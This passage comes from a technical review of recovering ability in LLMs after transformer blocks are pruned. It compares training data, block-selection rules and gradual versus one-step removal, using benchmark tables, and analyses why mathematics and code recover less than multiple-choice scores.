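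That second stage raised the average of six benchmarks only from 33.8% to 35.5% on the 8-billion-parameter model, far less than the gap Zhang and colleagues found. The studies used different kinds of pruning, and Jiang and colleagues added on-policy training after training on the original model's answers instead of comparing the two as alternatives. Training on the original's answers may therefore provide much of the benefit of on-policy training with less compute, at least for width-pruned models.

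### Which subjects the prompts cover

Zhang and colleagues also repeated their on-policy run without prompts from one of the three subjects. They added more prompts from the other two, so the number of prompts and training steps stayed the same.

| Prompts | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Open-ended instructions (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and general | 62.7 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 4.7 |
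| Without mathematics | 8.0 | 28.7 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| Without code | 58.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Without general instructions | 54.2 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 3.0 |

Without mathematics prompts in the training data, most of the mathematical recovery disappeared, and without code prompts, almost none of the programming ability returned. None of these runs supplied reference solutions, so the prompts mattered because they let the model practice that kind of problem with correction from the unpruned model.

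General instructions helped mathematics too: dropping them lowered the GSM8K score by 8.5 points, even though this made room for more mathematics prompts. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) reports that general data raised the overall average by 0.010, mixed data by 0.009, and data from a single domain by 0.005. General and mixed data did slightly better even on tests from that domain, and most of the improvement was in following instructions. These gains are tiny compared with the collapses in the table. A reasonable reading is that general data restores an ability that every test requires, such as doing what the prompt asks, but a skill that has collapsed also needs prompts that target it.

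### PASER: spending the data where the damage is

If coverage matters, the most damaged skills should perhaps get the most data. *PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) automates this by selecting a small part of a large instruction collection.

1. Cluster the instructions. An embedding model turns each instruction into a vector, and the method groups similar vectors. Each cluster should roughly match a skill, such as summarizing or logical reasoning.
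2. Score the damage. For each cluster, compute the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pruned and unpruned models' next-token probabilities on the dataset's answers. This is a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.
3. Divide the budget. A cluster with damage score $D_k$ receives $n_k = \lfloor B\,D_k / \sum_j D_j \rfloor$ of the $B$ examples.
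4. Select the examples. Within each cluster, take those with the highest divergence relative to their training cost, and skip any whose concepts appear to conflict with those already chosen.

The score in the last step is the example's divergence divided by $\log\left((|x|+|y|)^2\right)$, where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The squared total length is an estimate of the compute the example needs, but taking its logarithm leaves it with little effect on the score. By this estimate, a 1,000-token example needs 100 times as much compute as a 100-token one, but its divisor is only 1.5 times as large.

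In one experiment, width pruning lowered Llama-2-7B's average on seven multiple-choice tests from 62.9% to 57.8%. Training the pruned model on PASER's selection from Alpaca raised the average to 61.1%. Training it instead on a random selection lowered the average to 47.7%, and training it on all of Alpaca lowered it to 35.6%, the score expected from guessing.

He and colleagues attribute the poor result on Alpaca to irrelevant and conflicting examples in the data. A failed training run seems more likely, because a copy pruned by the same method gained 2.0 points when Ding and colleagues trained it on Alpaca. The results on LaMini, a collection of 2.58 million examples, look more reliable. Training on the full collection gave 62.7%, a random selection gave 60.9%, and PASER's selection gave 63.8%. PASER beat the full collection by about one point while using only a small fraction of the data.

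The main experiments used width pruning or zeroed individual weights, so they don't show how well the method works after block removal. The damage score also measures only how far a skill has fallen, and a badly damaged skill may respond to training quickly, slowly or not at all.

### Planning the mixture from short trial runs

Dhoka and colleagues tried to measure that response before choosing the data. They prepared six pools of self-generated answers, one for each of the five capabilities tested by writing and one for general instructions. Their planner first trains the pruned model on each pool alone, in separate runs of 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, for a total of 18 pilot runs. Including the three trials of which weights to train, described earlier, there are 21 pilot runs, which use 3.48 million tokens.

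The planner then fits a curve to the retention of each capability $c$:

$$\hat r_c = r_c^{(0)} + a_c\left(1 - e^{-x_c/\tau_c}\right)$$

Here $r_c^{(0)}$ is the retention before training, and $x_c$ is the number of useful tokens, including some credit for tokens from other pools. The ceiling $a_c$ is the most that training can add to retention, and $\tau_c$ sets how many tokens it takes to approach that ceiling. The planner uses these curves to pick the mixture with the highest predicted total retention for a one-million-token run, with at most 600,000 tokens from any one pool.

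A planned run therefore uses 4.48 million tokens in total. For a fair comparison, Dhoka and colleagues gave ordinary healing the same number of tokens, split evenly among the pools. The table shows mathematics retention, using the better of two versions of the planner. The damage-proportional rule allocates tokens in proportion to how far each capability fell, much as PASER does.

| Family | Even split, 1M | Damage-proportional, 1M | Planned, 1M plus 3.48M for pilots | Even split, 4.48M |
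|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Planning looks worthwhile on Llama and OLMo only if the pilots are left out of the training budget. When they are included, the longer even run is ahead in every family. Its capped mean retention is also slightly higher, at 0.86, 0.65, 0.79 and 0.78 in the order of the table, against 0.84, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.76 for the best plan, but these differences could be due to chance. The longer run's lead in mathematics is firmest on SmolLM2, the only family where it survives the test that also resamples training seeds. However, function-calling retention on SmolLM2 fell with longer training, from 0.93 after one million tokens to 0.77 after 4.48 million.

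The planner went wrong because short pilots can't tell a slow capability from a stuck one. When $x_c$ is much smaller than $\tau_c$, the curve reduces to

$$\hat r_c - r_c^{(0)} \approx \frac{a_c}{\tau_c}\,x_c$$

so the pilots reveal only the ratio of the ceiling to the time scale. A slow capability with a high ceiling barely moves over 300,000 tokens, and neither does one that can hardly improve at all. Measurement noise makes it worse. The planner scored its pilots on only 60 mathematics questions, and on SmolLM2 it estimated a ceiling of 0.04, which is about one question. Retention actually reached 0.34. On Qwen the estimate was 0.10 and retention reached 0.29. The planner had concluded that mathematics was nearly hopeless in these two families and gave it only 4% to 12% of the tokens. On Llama it made the opposite mistake, predicting full recovery of mathematics at 4.48 million tokens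 when the actual figure was 0.58.

In the OLMo results, retention seems to rise with the number of mathematics tokens, whether the extra tokens come from a different split or a longer run. An even split of one million tokens gave mathematics about 167,000 of them, and retention was 0.21. The better plan gave it about 600,000 and reached 0.35, and the longer even run gave it about 747,000 and reached 0.37. Giving mathematics 60% of the data might therefore match the planner without any pilots. Dhoka and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Pilots could still be worthwhile if one plan served many healing runs, but this is also untested.

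### When the healing data resembles the test

Many of these gains come from training data that resembles the benchmark. Besides the GSM8K training questions mentioned earlier, Dhoka and colleagues used instruction prompts with added checkable constraints, much like those in IFEval. Training on such data may raise a benchmark score without restoring the broader ability.

The results of Thangarasa and colleagues are consistent with this. With six blocks missing, healing on mathematics alone recovered 88% of what the model had lost on GSM8K, but only 12% of what it had lost on average across the other five tests. These results don't show how the model would do on unfamiliar mathematics, because none of the other five is a mathematics test.

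Overlap is less of a problem for comparisons between methods. Both of their healed copies were trained on the same problems, yet they scored 23 points apart on GSM8K, so overlap alone can't explain the advantage of self-generated answers. But overlap can hide differences between methods, and it may explain why removing randomly chosen blocks sometimes looks competitive after retraining. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* reports results for pruned models healed with ten passes over each benchmark's own training questions, which may have taught the task well enough to make up for a poor choice of blocks. At 25% removal, two ways of choosing blocks gave similar results, but at 50% the choice mattered even after healing.

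There is also a case for using such data. The test questions themselves are not in the training set, and the unpruned model could already solve problems of this kind, so the training may restore an old skill instead of teaching a new one. The benchmark score is a fair guide for an engineer whose users will send similar problems. The run by Zhang and colleagues without mathematics prompts, which reached 8% on GSM8K instead of 63%, is a better guide for skills outside the healing data.

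## Does it matter which blocks are removed, and how many?

Before retraining, a shortened model may work or fail completely depending on which blocks were removed. Retraining narrows the gap between sensible choices on multiple-choice tests, but large differences can remain when the model has to write its answers. Some choices still give poor results on every test after retraining.

### Multiple-choice scores after retraining

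Gromov and colleagues found that, before healing, removing the deepest blocks of Llama-2-70B did far more harm than a similarity-guided cut, but that the harm was about the same after healing. The two healed versions had almost the same loss on C4 text however many blocks were removed. On MMLU and BoolQ, the similarity-guided cut kept slightly more accuracy when a moderate number of blocks was removed, while cutting from the end perhaps allowed slightly more blocks to be removed before accuracy collapsed.

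The choice of blocks can still matter. Lu and colleagues used several rules to choose which quarter of the blocks to remove from each of four models, then retrained each result with LoRA. The table gives average accuracy on their eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 31%. The magnitude rule removes the blocks with the smallest weights. The Taylor rule uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a block's weights were set to zero.

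| Rule | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 54.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| From the end | 49.1% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Taylor | 29.6% | 48.7% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| Perplexity | 45.5% | 40.8% | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Block Influence | 39.3% | 41.9% | 49.5% | 40.8% |
| Magnitude | 29.9% | 38.9% | 46.0% | 30.2% |
| Random | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.4% | 31.1% |

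Removing blocks at random left three of the four models scoring at chance even after training. Removing blocks from the end scored highest on three models and a close second on Gemma, but its lead on Llama comes entirely from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart. On the other six tests, it averages 50.6%, behind the perplexity rule at 53.5% and the Taylor rule at 55.0%.

Block Influence's poor results may be due more to the calibration text than to the rule. Lu and colleagues computed it from ten passages of at most 128 tokens, and their Llama scored 24.2% on MMLU after retraining, which is chance level. Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, computed it from 2,048 instruction examples. The rule then picked blocks 21 to 28 (counting from zero) of the same model, and MMLU accuracy was 65.4% before any retraining, so the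 same rule evidently led the two studies to make very different cuts.

Before retraining, the choice of similarity measure matters in some models but not in others. Thangarasa and colleagues found little difference between Block Influence and angular distance on Llama-3.1-8B. Shopkhoev and colleagues removed each run of eight consecutive blocks in turn from Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was best where cosine distance was lowest, whereas cuts with a small Euclidean distance often had poor accuracy. Garcia tested whether two blocks were alike by copying one block's weights over the other's, or by exchanging the two. On Qwen3-8B, removing the blocks chosen with the exchange test raised perplexity several times less than removing those chosen with the copying test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to equally good cuts.

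### Written answers

The near-equality that Gromov and colleagues found does not hold on generative tests. Shrestha and colleagues removed eight blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and healed it on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts. Mean retention on multiple-choice tests was 0.903 when the blocks were chosen by Block Influence and 0.895 when they were removed from the end. On the four generative tests, it was 0.634 and 0.366, respectively.

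About two-thirds of that gap comes from XSUM, where the model kept 0.754 of its score under Block Influence and 0.029 under removal from the end. The drop on XSUM looks sudden rather than gradual. With only the last two blocks removed, the retrained model kept 0.871 of its GSM8K score but 0.037 of its XSUM score. One possible cause is that removing the final block disrupts something specific to short summaries, such as ending them at the right point. Gromov and colleagues always kept the final block, so repeating the experiment with that block in place would help check this.

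Leaving out XSUM measures mathematics and code more fairly, so the next table averages retention on only GSM8K, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, after the same healing and with about a quarter of the blocks removed. The greedy rule repeatedly removes the block whose removal lowers a benchmark score least, retesting all the remaining blocks each time.

| Model | Block Influence | From the end | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
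| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.594 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.337 | 0.151 | 0.427 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.375 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.315 | 0.180 | – |

No removal rule is best on every model. Removing blocks from the end is clearly worse than Block Influence on three models and slightly better on Mistral. Most of its advantage on Mistral comes from MBPP+, where even the unpruned model solves few problems. The greedy rule helps only Qwen, and nearly all of that gain is on GSM8K, where retention rises from 0.329 to 0.581. On MBPP+, retention falls slightly, from 0.398 to 0.374. If the blocks were chosen using GSM8K's training questions, as in the Qwen experiment described earlier, the greedy rule preserved little beyond the ability used to choose them.

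### How many blocks

Shrestha and colleagues also healed Llama-3.1-8B after removing fewer blocks, and measured how fast the shortened models process text. The table shows retention when Block Influence is used to choose which blocks to remove.

| Blocks removed | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Mean | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 32 | 0.932 | 0.811 | 0.726 | 0.977 | 0.861 | – |
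| 3 of 32 | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.558 | 0.963 | 0.800 | 1.13× |
| 6 of 32 | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.530 | 0.788 | 0.698 | 1.23× |
| 8 of 32 | 0.758 | 0.634 | 0.390 | 0.754 | 0.634 | 1.30× |

The paper gives speeds for cuts of roughly 10%, 18% and 25%. GPU memory fell from 15.0 gigabytes to 13.7, 12.5 and 11.7, and each block of this model takes up about 0.4 gigabytes, so these speeds belong to the rows with about three, six and eight blocks removed. The speeds are close to what we would expect if all the running time were spent in the blocks, in which case removing eight of 32 would make the model 1.33 times as fast.

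Shrestha and colleagues conclude that deeper cuts lose disproportionately more reasoning for the speed they add. Their results for Qwen fit this conclusion when blocks are removed from the end, with mean retention falling from 0.904 with two blocks removed to 0.547 with five and 0.263 with seven. Their results for Llama under Block Influence do not, because the first two blocks removed each lowered mean retention by about seven points, while the average over all eight was less than five.

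One reason may be that the QLoRA training itself lowered some scores. Without an unpruned control given the same training, we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.726 on MBPP+ came from removing two blocks.

The best rule can also change with the number of blocks removed, so a comparison at one number is a poor guide to another. When two of Qwen's 28 blocks were removed, taking them from the end scored 0.904 and the greedy rule scored 0.856. When seven were removed, the scores were 0.263 and 0.524.

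### One cut or many small ones

There are two ways to remove blocks one at a time. The one that takes less compute only re-scores the remaining blocks after each removal. *Prune&Comp* (2025) notes that this accounts for interactions between blocks, which a single round of scoring ignores. *Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scoring once and re-scoring give the same ranking when fewer than three blocks are removed, but that scoring once almost doubles the perplexity when six are removed. In *Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025), which removed a quarter of Llama-2-7B, re-scoring lowered perplexity from 9.26 to 7.08 and raised average accuracy from 56.2% to 60.6%, compared with scoring once.

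The version that needs more compute retrains the model after each removal, so that it never has to recover from a large loss all at once. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), a general comparison across several kinds of network, favours this approach for transformers and for heavy pruning. The evidence is weaker for removing whole blocks. Lu and colleagues gained less than two points from eight rounds of LoRA and judged the extra training not worth it.

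Wibowo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *IteRABRe*, ran the same comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed four, eight or twelve blocks, either all at once with one recovery run at the end, or one at a time with a recovery run after each. Each recovery run used LoRA distillation on 2.5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They report that gradual removal generally worked better, but much of the advantage comes from BoolQ. With twelve blocks missing, Llama's BoolQ accuracy was 38.1% after removal all at once and 62.2% after gradual removal. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" gets that score. Over the other nine tests, the average difference ranges from 1.3 points against gradual removal to 1.4 points in its favour. With eight blocks missing, Llama scored 23.8% on MMLU after gradual removal and 37.5% after removal all at once. Gradual removal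 also appears to have involved several times as much training, since it repeated the recovery run after every block.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for pruning gradually in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*. They remove a small part of the model, train what remains on a fresh share of a large collection of worked mathematics problems, and repeat. They compared this with removing all of those parts at once and training on the same data for the same number of hours. Llama-3-8B scored 54.7% on GSM8K before pruning, 52.5% after gradual removal and 44.6% after removal in one step. The corresponding scores for Gemma-2-9B were 70.0%, 70.6% and 58.7%. Removing 5% per step also worked better than removing 10% or 20%.

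The gap was widest when Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair Qwen2.5-7B. The gradually pruned model reached 84.9% on GSM8K, close to its original 85.7%, while the model pruned in one step stayed at 0%. This kind of training rewards correct answers, so a model that never produces one has almost nothing to learn from.

These results are limited evidence about block removal, for two reasons. First, most of the pruning was width pruning. Llama lost its last two blocks, plus 7,000 feed-forward neurons in each remaining block, so whole blocks made up only about a seventh of the parameters removed. Second, the claim of full recovery rests on a low baseline. Gemma's GSM8K score rose to 77.6% in the first few rounds, because the mathematics training helped more than the light pruning hurt. The final model kept about 91% of that score. None of these studies combines removing only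 whole blocks, training between removals, and testing written mathematics afterward, so the question remains open for depth pruning.

### Choosing the blocks jointly

Re-scoring still picks one block at a time, so an early pick can rule out a better combination. Jansen and colleagues instead score whole sets of blocks. They multiply the output of each block's attention and feed-forward parts by a number $\alpha_i$, which is 1 in the original model and 0 if block $i$ is removed. They then compute how the loss on each calibration example responds to a small change in each $\alpha_i$.

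Let $g_{s,i}$ be that derivative for example $s$ and block $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if block $i$ goes and 0 if it stays. A second-order approximation of the loss, with the matrix of second derivatives estimated from the gradients, leads to the problem

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_i g_{s,i}\,x_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = M$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and $M$ the number of blocks to remove. Multiplying out the square gives one term for each removed block and one for each pair. A pair adds to the total, which they call the energy, if its two blocks tend to push the loss in the same direction, and reduces it if they tend to offset each other.

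A full second-order approximation would also include a term for the average gradient. Jansen and colleagues drop this term because when they kept it, a pruned Qwen3-14B scored no better than chance on MMLU.

There are 10.5 million ways to remove eight blocks from 32, and a computer can check them all in seconds. Checking the 29 billion ways to remove eight from 80 took about two days. Tabu search, the heuristic used for larger problems, runs in seconds and found the true minimum in the cases that could be checked.

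The strongest result is for Llama-3.3-70B with half of its 80 blocks removed. Choosing the blocks jointly gave a score of 76.9% on MMLU, compared with 54.0% when they were chosen by Block Influence and 82.2% for the unpruned model. But neither pruned model was retrained, and both scored zero on GSM8K.

Jansen and colleagues did retrain two smaller models by distillation for about a day on four GPUs. The table compares their lowest-energy cut with Block Influence, Ding and colleagues' merging method, and a rule from Mistral AI based on the size of the hidden state before and after each block.

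| Model and cut | Rule | MMLU before retraining | MMLU after | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 of 32 | Joint | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| | Block Influence | 65.4% | 65.4% | 69.5% |
| | Merging | 24.1% | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| | Mistral AI's rule | 26.0% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 | Joint | 23.6% | 53.8% | 14.8% |
| | Block Influence | 22.9% | 56.9% | 10.1% |
| | Merging | 23.4% | 49.1% | 33.2% |
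| | Mistral AI's rule | 26.0% | 37.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, 12 of 40 | Joint | 71.8% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| | Block Influence | 61.6% | 66.0% | 78.6% |
| | Merging | 50.5% | 61.4% | 72.1% |
| | Mistral AI's rule | 25.0% | 46.0% | 67.3% |

After retraining, joint selection is roughly level with Block Influence. On Qwen, its ten-point lead on MMLU shrinks to three points, and it falls slightly behind on GSM8K. Scores before retraining again predict the final ones poorly. On Llama with eight blocks removed, merging and Mistral AI's rule both scored near chance on MMLU before retraining, but their GSM8K scores afterward were 30 points apart. With 16 blocks removed, merging scored lower than Block Influence on MMLU but more than three times as high on GSM8K. Each cut had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

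The lowest-energy selection isn't always the best one to remove either. With 16 of Llama's blocks removed, a higher-energy selection that included block 2 reached 21.5% on GSM8K, compared with 14.8% for the lowest-energy one. Jansen and colleagues recommend testing several low-energy candidates, which they still choose by hand. The calibration text also matters. On Qwen3-14B, choosing the blocks with Wikipedia text instead of instruction examples lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 27.1% before retraining.

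Jansen and colleagues removed eight blocks from Llama by Block Influence and reached 69.5% on GSM8K after training, against 70.0% for the unpruned model. This looks like full recovery, but it is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Shrestha and colleagues removed the same number of blocks from the same model, also by Block Influence, and reached 60.1%, against 79.3% unpruned. Different training probably explains part of the discrepancy. Jansen and colleagues distilled on up to 655 million tokens, while Shrestha and colleagues used QLoRA on about 90,000 prompts.

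The 70.0% may also understate what the unpruned model can do. In the same paper, removing eight blocks chosen by Block Influence from the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised its GSM8K score from 76.7% to 90.1% without any training. Removing blocks is unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic, but it may have changed the format of its answers to one that the grader could parse.

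## Why do mathematics and code recover less than multiple-choice scores?

Part of the gap comes from guessing, which earns points only on the multiple-choice tests. The rest is a real loss of ability. Retrained models still make mistakes on sums with one-digit answers, and a long solution has many steps where such a mistake can make the final answer wrong. They also set problems up incorrectly far more often than the original models did. The training data limits recovery too, since some badly damaged skills return almost completely when the data includes enough practice in them.

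### Reasoning or length?

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why removing deep blocks raises a model's loss but hardly affects its MMLU score. Deep blocks might be unnecessary for storing knowledge but useful for complicated computation, such as reasoning. Alternatively, a model might need deep blocks whenever it has to write many tokens before it answers. To distinguish between these explanations, they used the earlier tests of Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag and on MMLU with written reasoning, and added GSM8K.

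GSM8K and HellaSwag scores began to fall with the first blocks removed, while MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning. Writing many tokens was therefore evidently harmless in itself, which favours the first explanation. The HellaSwag result also supports it. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so whether the model chooses or writes its answer does not fully determine which scores hold up.

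This is early evidence from one model, and both parts of it could be explained another way. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on next-token prediction, which gets worse with every block removed, so they may have fallen for that reason, whether or not the test requires reasoning. On MMLU, a model can write a poor argument and still choose the right letter, whereas on GSM8K it has to reach the final number through its working.

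### Arithmetic without a written solution

Shrestha and colleagues tested calculation more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B small problems with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and scored it in two ways. The first test used a single token and checked whether the model gave the correct digit a higher probability than the other nine. In the second, the model wrote a free answer and a program extracted the number. For the pruned copy, they removed seven of the model's 28 blocks, chosen by Block Influence, then used QLoRA to train it on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts to recover lost capability.

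| Model | Single token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 96% | 80% |
| Blocks removed | 37% | 22% |
| Retrained | 74% | 59% |

Removing blocks lowered single-token accuracy by 59 points, and retraining restored 37 of them. Errors can't accumulate across a single-token answer, so accumulation doesn't explain this loss. Accuracy on written answers fell by 58 points and also regained 37. It was 15 or 16 points below single-token accuracy at every stage, including before pruning, so accumulating errors explain almost none of the loss that remains on these problems.

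The answers were short, however, so errors had little chance to accumulate. The single-token version also tests more than arithmetic, because the model has to do both operations in one pass through its blocks and can't write down the 12 on the way. A shortened model has fewer blocks for this, so it may fail on a problem that it could solve in two written steps. The unpruned model's 80% on written answers looks low for a model that solves 89.4% of GSM8K, which suggests that the program misread some answers or that the prompt suited the model badly.

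Other families showed the same pattern. Across three of them, single-token accuracy averaged 72.5% before pruning, 29% after pruning and 51.1% after retraining, so retraining recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

For code, the matching basic skill is keeping brackets balanced. One pruned model, asked for a function that counts the changes needed to make a list a palindrome, wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which is a syntax error in Python. Shrestha and colleagues tested this skill on 200 Python expressions, each missing only its last closing bracket, which could be round, square or curly. The unpruned Qwen supplied the right bracket 85% of the time, the pruned copy 40%, and the retrained copy 49.5%.

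Retraining therefore recovered only about a fifth of the loss on brackets, compared with almost two thirds on arithmetic. Even the 49.5% may overstate the retrained model's ability. If the three kinds of bracket were equally common, a model that could detect only that a bracket was missing would guess the right kind a third of the time.

On the coding benchmarks, retrained models still wrote programs with unbalanced brackets and undefined variables. Invalid code was more common on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+, which supplies the first lines of each program. On HumanEval+, many of the retrained Qwen's programs ran, but far fewer gave correct results.

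### From small slips to failed solutions

A loss of basic skill and an accumulation of errors can work together. Suppose a solution needs $k$ calculations, and the model gets each one right with probability $p_0$ before pruning and $p_h$ after retraining. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, retention on whole problems is

$$r \approx \left(\frac{p_h}{p_0}\right)^k$$

For Qwen's single-token arithmetic, the ratio is 74/96, or 0.77. Multiplying this ratio once per calculation gives a retention of 0.59 for two calculations in a row, 0.35 for four and 0.12 for eight. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and the retrained Qwen's actual retention on GSM8K was 0.329. For a multiple-choice question that depends on a single judgement, the 0.77 would apply only once.

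The agreement is partly luck, because calculation errors are not the main reason the retrained model fails. Shrestha and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol classify the mistakes in 100 wrong GSM8K solutions from the unpruned Qwen and 100 from the retrained one. They report that the number of logic errors hardly changed, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23.

Those counts are shares of a fixed sample, but the retrained model fails on 70.6% of the problems, nearly seven times the original's 10.6%. Multiplying the shares by these failure rates gives the last two columns of the table.

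| Kind of error | Original, per 100 errors | Retrained, per 100 errors | Original, share of all problems | Retrained, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning or setup | 67 | 66 | 7.1% | 46.6% |
| Calculation only | 14 | 23 | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Right answer not extracted | 18 | 6 | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Of the 60 points the model lost, about 40 come from wrong reasoning or setup and about 18 from solutions with a calculation error, alone or combined with a logic error. Calculation errors grew faster but account for less of the loss, so the arithmetic test shows that something basic is missing but is a poor estimate of the total loss.

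The audit covered only 100 errors per model, so a rise from 14 to 23 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.1). The rise from 15 to 28 in all solutions containing a calculation error is less likely to be. The categories also don't show where a solution first went wrong. If a model lost track of a quantity halfway through, the solution would probably be classed as a reasoning error, even if the cause was a wrong token some lines earlier.

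### More training, and training aimed at the test

Shrestha and colleagues tried several ways of strengthening the recovery training, the most favourable of which used the benchmark's own training problems. The unpruned model wrote eight answers to each of the 7,473 problems, and the pruned model trained on about 54,000 of those answers for two epochs, updating all its weights. The table compares this with their other runs, all with about a quarter of the blocks removed. A few entries are calculated from the retention figures.

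| Recovery training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Block Influence | Qwen2.5-7B, greedy rule | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 79.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 46.1% |
| General self-generated answers, QLoRA | 60.1% | 29.4% | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| The same answers, full fine-tuning | – | 41.5% | – | – |
| About ten times as many answers, QLoRA | – | 47.9% | – | – |
| General answers, then reinforcement learning on GSM8K | – | 37.4% | – | 28.5% |
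| Self-generated GSM8K answers, full fine-tuning | 51.5% | – | 65.2% | 11.3% |

No run restores the original score. The last row slightly overstates the recovery because it gives the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training.

Llama did better, at 60.1%, after training on general prompts with QLoRA than after training on GSM8K problems with every weight trainable. The GSM8K row is therefore not an upper limit on what training of this size can recover. The GSM8K run probably suffered from narrow data, because it repeated the same few thousand problems, while Dolci offered about 90,000 different prompts. Zhang and colleagues' finding that general instructions help mathematics fits this explanation. The two runs also differed in learning rate, so data may not be the whole cause.

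Mistral's 11.3% has a more specific problem, which is that most of the answers the pruned model learned to imitate were wrong. Shrestha and colleagues found that only 42.6% of Mistral's training answers were correct, compared with 94.3% of Qwen's and 86.0% of Llama's. Keeping only the correct answers would have been a better test. Errors in the data cannot explain the shortfall in Qwen and Llama, whose answers were mostly correct.

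Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it rewards the model's own correct solutions instead of supplying answers to imitate. It raised Mistral from 18.2% to 28.5%, the best result for that model, though accuracy dropped sharply when training continued beyond 1,500 steps. Qwen gained eight points. Mistral had seven blocks removed in this experiment and eight in the GSM8K fine-tuning, which may explain some of the difference between its two results.

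The run with ten times the data shows how an average can hide what happened. These are the retention figures for Qwen with blocks removed by Block Influence:

| Training | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 0.329 | 0.283 | 0.398 | 0.861 | 0.468 |
| Full fine-tuning, same data | 0.464 | 0.300 | 0.391 | 0.781 | 0.484 |
| QLoRA, about ten times the data | 0.536 | 0.408 | 0.261 | 0.715 | 0.480 |

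Full fine-tuning and more data both raised retention on GSM8K substantially, but the mean stayed nearly constant because summarization and MBPP+ got worse. Without XSUM, the average over mathematics and code rises from 0.337 to 0.402. Shrestha and colleagues conclude from the nearly constant mean that neither QLoRA nor the size of the data set causes the recovery gap, but the GSM8K results suggest that both contribute to it on that benchmark.

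The fall on MBPP+, from 31.5% to 20.6% of problems solved, is hard to explain because the other coding test improved. The format of the answers in the larger data set may have caused it, but nobody has checked. With one model and one run per setting, the safest conclusion is that more data of this kind helps some written tasks and harms others. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

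### A collapsed skill that comes back

Mathematics is among the abilities that block removal damages most, but function calling shows that the amount of damage doesn't predict how hard a skill is to restore. The table gives retention in each family before and after the million-token LoRA run by Dhoka and colleagues.

| Family | Function calling | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
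| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 → 0.88 | 0.07 → 0.38 | 0.43 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.58 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 → 0.93 | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.70 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 → 0.97 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

In three of the four families, function calling even overtook instruction following, which had survived the cut much better. OLMo's instruction following barely moved.

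Function calling also requires a written answer and is marked strictly, so a single misplaced bracket can make an answer wrong. The need to write an exact answer token by token therefore can't explain why mathematics recovers less, at least for short answers. The result also makes the finding on brackets less pessimistic, since these models clearly relearned to close them in one familiar format.

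Function calling probably recovers more than mathematics because the model can copy most of a function call from the request and the list of available functions, and arrange it in a fixed pattern. Before healing, most of the failures in Llama and Qwen were errors in that pattern. In a mathematics solution, the model has to compute numbers that don't appear in the question, each from the previous ones.

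The function-calling data resembled the test, which will have made recovery look easier than it would be with unfamiliar tools. This can't explain the contrast with mathematics, because the mathematics data came from GSM8K's own training questions and was, if anything, closer to its test.

### Longer reasoning

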